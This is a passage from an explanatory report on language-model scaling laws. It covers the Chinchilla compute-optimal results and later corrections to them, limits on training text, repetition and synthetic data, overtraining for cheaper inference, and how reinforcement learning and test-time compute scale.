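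As expected, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher did, including in every section of the Pile, a public collection of varied texts. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16, which is 7.6% lower than Gopher's 7.75. The equation predicts a fall of about 5.5% on DeepMind's own mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised caution about these results, because a model that has seen four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages.

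For this reason they put more weight on question-answering tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. A difference of around 0.05 nats can apparently accompany a large difference in how many questions a model gets right. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

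However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of allocation. Chinchilla also used a newer optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and had a slightly different tokeniser and mix of text. In a trial on a model with 680 million parameters, the first two changes clearly lowered the loss by themselves. The compute budgets were also only approximately equal. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two comparable runs at that scale.

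A smaller experiment removed most of these differences. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, while DeepMind's first method gave 2.86 billion. Hoffmann's group trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss. Together with Chinchilla's broad lead, this is good evidence that the 2020 rule made models too large, but much weaker evidence for any exact ratio of training tokens to parameters.

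### The error in the parametric fit

The three methods agreed less closely than they seemed to. At Gopher's budget, the third method, a parametric equation, gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, with about 60 tokens per parameter, while the first gives 67 billion, with about 22. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the third method produced smaller estimates and attributed this to curvature in the data.

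Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a simpler reason. Their team at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reconstructed 245 of the runs from a graph in the DeepMind paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. They excluded five runs trained on very little text that had unusually high losses, then fitted the same equation to the other 240.

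| Quantity | Published fit | Corrected fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Exponent for best model size | 0.46 | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Best model for Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
| Tokens for that model | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |

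The last two rows follow from the minimisation above. Under the corrected equation, the best model is almost exactly the one DeepMind built, and the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter agrees with the first two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that DeepMind had not sized Chinchilla using its own parametric fit, which by their calculation implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence interval for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu's team estimated that such precision would take some 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The result was so small that the program stopped before it reached the best values. The same thing happened each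 time the group refitted the equation to resampled data, so the estimates hardly varied and the confidence interval came out too narrow.

Rounding caused further error. The paper gave β as 0.28, but comments in its source files gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the text term about 13% larger. It also reduces the recommended model size for Gopher's compute budget from 40 billion parameters to 32 billion.

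With the corrected values, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The gap is half as large as before, but by the corrected equation, a well-balanced model could still have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The higher floor also leaves less to gain from scaling. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.16 nats above the corrected floor, compared with 0.25 above the floor in the published equation.

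Even the corrected estimates are imprecise. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outliers back, B rose from about 2,000 to 12,500, with a standard error of nearly 62,000, although the recommended ratio only moved to 26 tokens per parameter. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The best model for a budget of 10²⁶ operations could therefore have two trillion parameters and be trained on 8 trillion tokens, or have 650 billion parameters and be trained on 26 trillion tokens.

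As in the 2020 experiments, the optimum is fairly flat. The corrected equation puts the best ratio at that scale at about 16 tokens per parameter. If that is right, a company that used 4 would need roughly 19% more compute to reach the same loss, and one that used 40 would need 8% more. Even these small increases would cost a large amount of money.

### Why the 2020 rule was different

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 rule to OpenAI's learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had planned the schedule for about 130 billion tokens, so a model measured well before the end still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than a run planned for that length would have reached. They argued that making short runs look worse in this way biased the rule toward large models. They showed that a badly timed schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split of compute between model size and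 training data.

In 2024 two groups tested this explanation and found it mostly wrong. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed instead to the way OpenAI had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, while Hoffmann's group included them. In a large model this hardly matters, but in a small one the embeddings can outweigh everything else. Pearce and Song fitted the relation

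total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N here excludes the embeddings. The two parts are equal at about 10 million parameters each, which is well inside the range that OpenAI tested.

This distorts the exponent. For example, two models with 1 million and 41 million parameters outside the embeddings have about 5.7 million and 57 million in total, by the formula. If the larger model also gets ten times as much text, then counting all parameters, size grows tenfold and compute a hundredfold, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Without the embeddings, size grows 41-fold and compute 410-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.62. The best split between model size and text also changes, because the compute used by the embeddings is no longer counted.

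Pearce and Song worked out the full effect by using the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes. When they left out the embeddings, the best model size grew with compute as C^0.74 using the published constants and C^0.78 using the corrected ones, close to OpenAI's 0.73. The true relation in this range is a curve, but a power law fits it so well that nobody would have noticed the difference. They then trained five very small models, with up to 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run changed the exponent by only a few hundredths.

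In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's setup as closely as they could, then corrected one feature at a time, in over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. They aimed to reproduce an exponent of 0.88, which was OpenAI's figure before its correction for batch size.

| Setup | Exponent for best model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for best model size, RefinedWeb |
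|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer included in compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's models used the same table of numbers for this layer and for the embeddings, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues left out the layer's compute. The omitted compute was about 10% of the total for the larger models in Porian's set and about 90% for the smallest. Pearce and Song had found a similar problem by counting parameters.

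Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs from near zero. OpenAI used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models with small compute budgets should have finished training before then, but they had to continue to get past the warmup. This made the optimal amount of text look too large at low compute. As compute increased, the optimal amount of text therefore appeared to grow slowly, and most of the added compute appeared to belong in larger models. Porian and colleagues made the warmup proportional to model size, which lowered the exponent by another 0.1.

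The last correction concerned the optimiser. With OpenAI's fixed batch size, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian's group chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a setting that controls how long the optimiser averages past gradients. The exponent was then almost exactly 0.5, even though the learning rate stayed constant throughout training. Learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split.

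The two explanations overlap and differ mainly on how much the warmup contributed. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this, because they changed the warmup in real training runs at roughly OpenAI's scale, with about a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. One weakness of their study is that they tuned the optimiser on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They checked for this and thought the effect was small.

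### The 2026 refits

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) mainly concerns artificial data, but it also reports results for two-layer transformers trained on ordinary web text with a context of 100 tokens. As compute increased, the optimal numbers of parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate when embeddings were counted. When embeddings were excluded, the exponents were 0.74 for parameters, close to OpenAI's figure, and 0.39 for tokens, which was less close.

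These results support Pearce and Song. They fit less well with Porian and colleagues' emphasis on training settings, since Barkeshli's group recovered both rules without changing the learning-rate schedule. But that group used batches of only about 51,000 tokens, a tenth of OpenAI's, so its small models got many more training steps. The experiments may therefore have avoided the faults that Porian's group had to correct. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that the other factors might matter more in deeper models.

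They are more critical of the Chinchilla equation itself. They fitted it to a random 80% of the runs, using the losses that Besiroglu's team had recovered, and predicted the rest. They then did the same with a small neural network. Over 20 random splits, the network's average squared error was a little over half the equation's. They also fitted a separate curve for each model size and found that β varied from about 0.3 to 0.6, though the equation assumes that it is the same for every model. They recommend using the network instead of the equation.

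That advice suits someone who wants to fill gaps between existing runs, which is what a random split tests. A company planning its largest run has to predict far beyond its data, where no observations constrain a flexible curve. The largest budget in DeepMind's second method, for example, was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's. The better fit also barely changes the practical conclusion, since the network gives exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for tokens, against 0.51 and 0.49 from the corrected equation.

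Barkeshli and colleagues also measured, on real models, how much the exponent changes when a fit leaves out the irreducible loss. They fitted loss against model size for six of the openly released Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the irreducible loss nearly halved the exponent and made the average squared error almost ten times as large. They expect the same problem in OpenAI's 2020 results for language, which also left it out. Pearce and Song had shown a similar effect for compute. The Chinchilla equation implies that the reducible loss falls as C^−0.16 to C^−0.18, but when Pearce and Song fitted a line to small models without the irreducible loss or the embeddings, they got about C^−0.07, near OpenAI's original C^−0.057. Much of the apparent conflict between the two laboratories' exponents therefore comes from the choice of equation.

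The second DeepMind method also relies on an approximation. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* explains that researchers like the method because fitting parabolas is much more stable than fitting five constants at once. But the valley is a true parabola only very close to its lowest point. Further out it is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so a fitted parabola slightly misplaces the minimum. With the corrected α and β, which are nearly equal, the error should be small, but it could be larger for other data or designs.

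Researchers are also still changing the equation. The Chinchilla form adds separate penalties for model size and amount of text, so more text helps a small model as much as a large one. In OpenAI's 2020 equation, the benefit of more text depends on model size. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two ideas in an equation that mostly has lower errors than the Chinchilla form. In one test far outside the fitted range, the new equation's error was about a sixth as large, but in another the errors were almost equal.

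The best ratio of tokens to parameters may also not stay constant if companies change how they train. Barkeshli and colleagues used a method called maximal update parameterisation, which sets initial values and learning rates so that wide and narrow networks learn in a similar way. With this method, the best model size grew as C^0.42 and the best amount of text as C^0.58. If this held at large scale, a thousandfold increase in compute would triple the best number of tokens per parameter. So far the evidence comes only from networks with two and four layers.

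## Experiments with limited text and heavily used models

The compute-optimal rule assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text and leaves out the cost of running the model after training. A shortage of text makes it worth spending more compute on each token, while heavy use makes it worth training small models on far more tokens.

### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) estimated that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too low in quality to train on and accounts for training on good text several times. They gave an 80% chance that the largest training runs would first use all of this text between 2026 and 2032.

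By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, which would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to train. Villalobos's team put the limit at 5 × 10²⁸ operations and expected companies to reach it in 2028. But many companies overtrain their models, using more tokens than is compute-optimal. At five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the text would run out by 2027, and at a hundred times, by 2025. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about ten times the optimal ratio.

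The first version of this study, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages were at least as good for training as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock of text by five. They also found that models could train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate therefore grew at least tenfold in two years, mostly because researchers learned to use text better, and it could grow again for the same reason.

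Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite figures showing that the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year, while the amount of web text grows by 3%. If the optimal amount of training text grows as the square root of compute, a company following that trend needs twice as much text every year.

### Repeating the same text

Until 2023, most developers of large language models trained them on each text only once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) measured how repeating text affects a model's loss. The study trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes through the same text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once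 on 178 billion tokens. According to OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, using 10% less compute would raise the loss by about as much.

Muennighoff and colleagues kept the Chinchilla equation but replaced the number of tokens, D, with a smaller effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. When R is small, repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones. Four passes are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. The multiple never exceeds 16, however many passes are made.

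"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" discounts surplus parameters in the same way as repeated data and finds that surplus parameters lose value faster than extra passes over the data. It therefore recommends putting slightly more of any new compute into passes than into parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla rule suggests reached a lower loss than a model of the suggested size.

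In this formula extra passes can never do harm, but some of the runs with many passes got worse partway through training. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team left most such runs out of the fit. The formula works well for the first few passes but poorly for heavy repetition.

### Unlimited compute and very little text

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

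The main remedy was weight decay, which pulls every parameter toward zero and makes it harder for a model to memorise its text. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change the loss fell steadily with model size, toward an estimated limit of 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the usual settings. Kim's team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Combining this averaging with larger models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. They calculated that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss.

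That multiple relies on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best combination Kim's team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. At 16 passes per model, training it takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 11,000 times as many as one compute-optimal pass over the same 200 million tokens. Running five models also takes more compute than running one, but the team could train a single small model on the output of an eight-model group and keep 83% of the group's advantage. They expect similar savings in text at larger scales, but they repeated the experiments with only up to 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times less text than large companies use.

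### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tried to cover both plentiful and scarce text with one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β.

In their notation, D is the fresh text and D′ is the text derived from it by repetition or paraphrasing. The value of a derived token relative to a fresh one is η, a number between 0 and 1. It falls as D′ grows, so the derived text can never be worth more in total than a certain multiple of the fresh text. Muennighoff's team had treated this multiple as a constant, but Qin and colleagues let it vary and found that it shrank as models grew. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit for repetition gives a multiple of about 14 for a model with 30 million parameters and about 4 for one with 600 million.

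The equation divides training into three regimes:

- Training is compute-bound while more derived text still lowers the loss.
- It is data-bound once derived text has given all it can, so that only fresh text helps.
- It is model-bound when more text of any kind is useless and only a larger model would help.

According to the fit, the compute-bound range narrows as models grow, so a large laboratory would gain less from repeating training data than a small one. Qin and colleagues extrapolate further and recommend four passes over the data only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained near the Chinchilla ratio, and fewer for larger models.

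These recommendations rest on models with at most 600 million parameters. When Qin's team fitted the equation to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8%. That is more than the gain from doubling the compute, so the equation is too imprecise to determine how many passes a far larger model should make over its training text.

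Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly instead of fitting a law. For each run with repeated text, they looked up how much fresh text had given the same loss to a model of the same size. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. Qin and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with repeats losing value as tokens per parameter increased. Chai and Xiong's measurements are more convincing here, because a tiny error in a fitted law greatly changes the inferred value of a token where the loss curve is nearly flat. But they used no weight decay, and using it would probably have made repetition less harmful.

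They also explain why earlier studies disagreed about large models. The extra loss from repetition was almost proportional to

(passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens.

If two models are trained on the same text, the larger one should make fewer passes over it. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, about four passes were best at every size.

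Researchers still disagree about how to divide compute between parameters and passes over the data. Chai and Xiong would increase both equally until the loss stops falling. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for overfitting and conclude that, beyond some level of compute, a larger model with fewer passes does better, which is the opposite of Muennighoff's advice.

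### Synthetic text

A company short of text can also have a language model write more. In 2024 Villalobos's team thought that such synthetic text had reliably helped only in narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. The evidence that it helps has since become stronger, at least for rewriting, in which a model turns an existing document into, say, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers.

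Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included the cost of the rewriting. The rewriter has to process both the original and the new version, but with a small rewriter this is cheap. In their largest run, which trained a 22-billion-parameter model with the help of a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, it came to less than 2% of the compute. From smaller runs they had predicted that rewrites should make up 32% of the training text at this budget of 10²² operations, and that share did best of the four they tried. The model averaged 0.983 bits per byte on a varied collection of texts, against 1.061 for a model trained only on human text. (Bits per byte is the loss per byte of text instead of per token, so lower is better.)

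Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrasing would stop helping at about 7 billion parameters, and this result counts against that projection. However, about a third of the average gain came from a single collection of computer code. The rewriter had trained on plenty of code and the human text contained little, so the rewrites probably passed on knowledge from the rewriter's training. The rewrites made no difference on one large sample of ordinary English web pages, and they helped less when the researchers started from a better collection of human text.

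A second experiment is more relevant to a company that has run out of text. Roberts and Ahmed's group took 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriter only on those, apart from a small set of examples that taught it to follow instructions. Each rewriter was the same size as the final model and could add little outside knowledge. Mixtures of original and rewritten text still beat the best result from repeating the original text at every model size up to 3 billion parameters. With enough compute for 24 passes, the largest model did best when rewrites made up 71% of the mixture.

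Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a model's own output made later models worse, an effect known as model collapse. They avoided it by keeping the human text in the mixture. In the 22-billion-parameter experiment, a model trained on rewrites alone did worse on general text than one trained on the 32% mixture. Synthetic text currently looks like a good way to get more out of human text, but it is unproven as a replacement.

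### Smaller models for heavy use

Training happens once, but every token that a model reads or writes for its users costs about 2 × N operations. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore minimised the lifetime cost,

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T,

where T is the number of tokens served. A smaller model needs more training text to reach the same loss, but it is cheaper for every token afterwards.

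Suppose a company wants a smaller model that is as good as Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected Chinchilla equation, Chinchilla's size term is 0.081 nats and its text term is 0.075. Halving the parameters raises the size term to 0.103, so the text term has to fall to 0.053, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
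|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Compute per token served | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Total after serving 1 trillion tokens | 7.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Total after serving 10 trillion tokens | 19.9 × 10²³ | 14.7 × 10²³ |

The smaller model costs 30% more to train but becomes cheaper overall after about 2.6 trillion tokens. After 10 trillion tokens, it has saved 26% of the total cost. In their own example, Sardana and colleagues replace a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one and save 17% over 2 trillion tokens. But the company has to guess the demand before it starts training.

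By the same equation, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, because its size term alone would be too large. Sardana's team trained 47 models to test extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, and they found no evidence of a minimum size. This is compatible with the equation's limit, because a loss can keep falling without ever reaching a particular level. They also found that equations fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimate the benefit of more text beyond that, so very small models are somewhat less worthwhile than the formula implies.

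### Many attempts at each problem

The case for small models gets stronger if users run the model several times on each problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose model size, amount of training text and number of attempts together. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 75% chance of at least one right answer in 27 attempts.

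The study fixed separate computing budgets for training and use. With 2 × 10⁹ operations per generated token, a 901-million-parameter model can make one attempt, while a 37-million-parameter model can make 27. Roberts and Cho's group fitted two equations to 106 models. According to both, models should be far smaller and trained on far more text than under the Chinchilla rule.

They then tested this on real models, all trained with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On simple reasoning problems, the 37-million-parameter model, with roughly 3,000 training tokens per parameter, succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 18% for the 901-million-parameter model. The advantage remained after further training on three of the tasks.

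This measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a person or program has to recognise the right answer. That is realistic for code that must pass a test, but much less so for a question whose answer nobody can check. Some of the advantage comes from having 27 guesses instead of one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on some tasks even the winners solved under 2% of the problems. Large models could plausibly show the same pattern, but the exact ratios are not yet a sound basis for planning one.

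### Competition for text

Overtraining saves chips by using more text. In the example above, the company needs 2.6 times as many tokens to halve the size of its model. If it has to repeat text to get them, each extra pass improves the model less, and the smaller model has less of an advantage. Good human text therefore became scarce alongside chips, and companies started to pay for it. Fortune (2024) reported that they were racing to secure text through deals for Reddit posts and news articles. Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading laboratories still spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

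Other kinds of data may postpone a shortage of text. According to The Decoder, another Epoch AI study found that data was the most uncertain constraint on growth to 2030, and that images, video and audio might triple the supply. Epoch AI (2025) still expected scaling to continue until 2030. Private messages are another large source, but Villalobos's team doubted that anyone would train on them at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them.

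## Experiments on reinforcement learning and on computation at the time of use

After pretraining, a company can spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL), or on longer reasoning and repeated attempts each time someone uses the model.

RL for reasoning relies on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. A typical algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and the rewards are +1 and −1, the average is −0.5, so a right answer is 1.5 above average and a wrong one 0.5 below. The algorithm makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and the tokens of the rest less probable. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, so it has to succeed occasionally before RL can help.

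Models trained this way write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Longer reasoning uses more tokens and therefore more inference compute.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Accuracy rose with RL compute in one graph and with the compute used to answer in the other. Both graphs had a logarithmic compute axis, and the points lay close to a straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of percentage points. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such a graph looks like steady progress even though the compute required multiplies at every step.

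OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes in its o1 plots and did not make clear what the training axis measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was probably RL compute alone, because including pretraining compute would have required OpenAI to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pretraining.

On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

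### Repeated attempts

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Without a checker to identify a correct answer, picking one of the ten at random still gives only a 10% chance of being right.

Real attempts are less independent than this because they come from the same model and share its gaps and misreadings, so failures cluster on the same problems. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average success rate is still 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45% of the problems, and no number of attempts can solve more than half.

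Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested the effect of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests. An open model solved 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250, beating the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slower rise. The failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but a few problems have such low success rates that the average over all problems improves only as a power law.

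Brown's group also showed that generating more answers helps little without a reliable way to pick the right one. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the share with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When the group had to choose a final answer by voting or with a scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

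RL can also make a model's attempts more alike. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and found that RL on mathematics reduced the average number of distinct strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On many tasks, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024. But on a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

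### When inference compute can replace a larger model

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked whether a small model with extra inference compute could match one about 14 times as large. They tested two methods on competition mathematics problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. In one, the model repeatedly revised its own answer. In the other, a second model scored each step of a solution and guided a search for better ones. Revision suited easy questions, where the first answer was often nearly right, while hard questions needed a mix of revisions and new attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty sometimes matched the usual approach of picking the best of many independent answers, while using a quarter of the compute.

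For a fair comparison, they gave both models the same total compute for training and use. Multiplying the parameters by M, with the same training text, multiplies both costs by M. If the company builds the small model instead, it can put the savings into inference, and the compute available for each answer grows by a factor of

M + 3 × (pretraining tokens / tokens generated in use) × (M − 1).

With M = 14, a company that generates 0.16 tokens during use for every pretraining token can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. At 22 tokens per pretraining token, the factor is only about 16, because the compute saved in training is spread over far more answers.

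The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions or when use was light, while the large model was usually better on hard questions or under heavy use. Sardana and colleagues had earlier found that heavy use favours small models, but they first trained the small model on more text until it was as good as the large one, so it needed no extra tokens to answer. Snell's small model had to use extra tokens on every question to make up for being weaker.

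The comparison somewhat favored the small model. It gave the larger model only one attempt at each question and excluded the compute used to judge difficulty, which took 2,048 sampled answers per question. Even so, extra inference compute helped very little on the hardest questions.

### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's graphs showed that more RL compute helped o1, but they gave other researchers no equation to test. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study done largely at Meta, supplied one after more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The group held back 1,000 of these, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each held-out problem 16 times. The average success rate R followed

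R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling that the run approaches with unlimited compute. C is compute in GPU-hours, and Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, then in a nearly straight line, and then gradually flattens. Far beyond Cmid, it approaches A as a power law.

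The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, close to the accuracy of about 0.65 at which the run flattened. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or perfect accuracy. When Khatri and colleagues left out the points before 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645.

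This is good evidence for the S-curve over the power law, but the forecast was easier than it sounds because little gain remained to predict. By the fitted values, the run had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and would have made 98% after 100,000.

The group's main aim was to compare training methods. They tested choices one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL, and then varied the scale of training.

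| ScaleRL run | Ceiling, A | GPU-hours to half the gain, Cmid | Steepness, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters, batch of 768 answers) | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the highest performance the model could reach, so a short trial would have wrongly favoured shorter answers and smaller batches. The larger model surpassed the smaller model's final performance with one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

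Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It reduces a mismatch that disturbs training, in which the programs that generate answers and the programs that train on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Replacing a common loss function, DAPO, with either of two newer ones also raised the ceiling considerably. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers and how to rescale the rewards, mainly affected efficiency. Letting some chips keep generating answers while others updated the model also mainly affected efficiency, by cutting idle time, although according to an appendix to the study it raised the ceiling too.

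The division between ceiling and efficiency is not entirely firm. The group reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the ceilings were within about 0.02 of each other, the margin of error between identical runs, even without the precision fix or with the old loss function. The ceiling therefore seems to depend on the recipe as a whole, and fixing one fault matters less if the other choices already compensate for it.

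### How pretraining affects the return on RL

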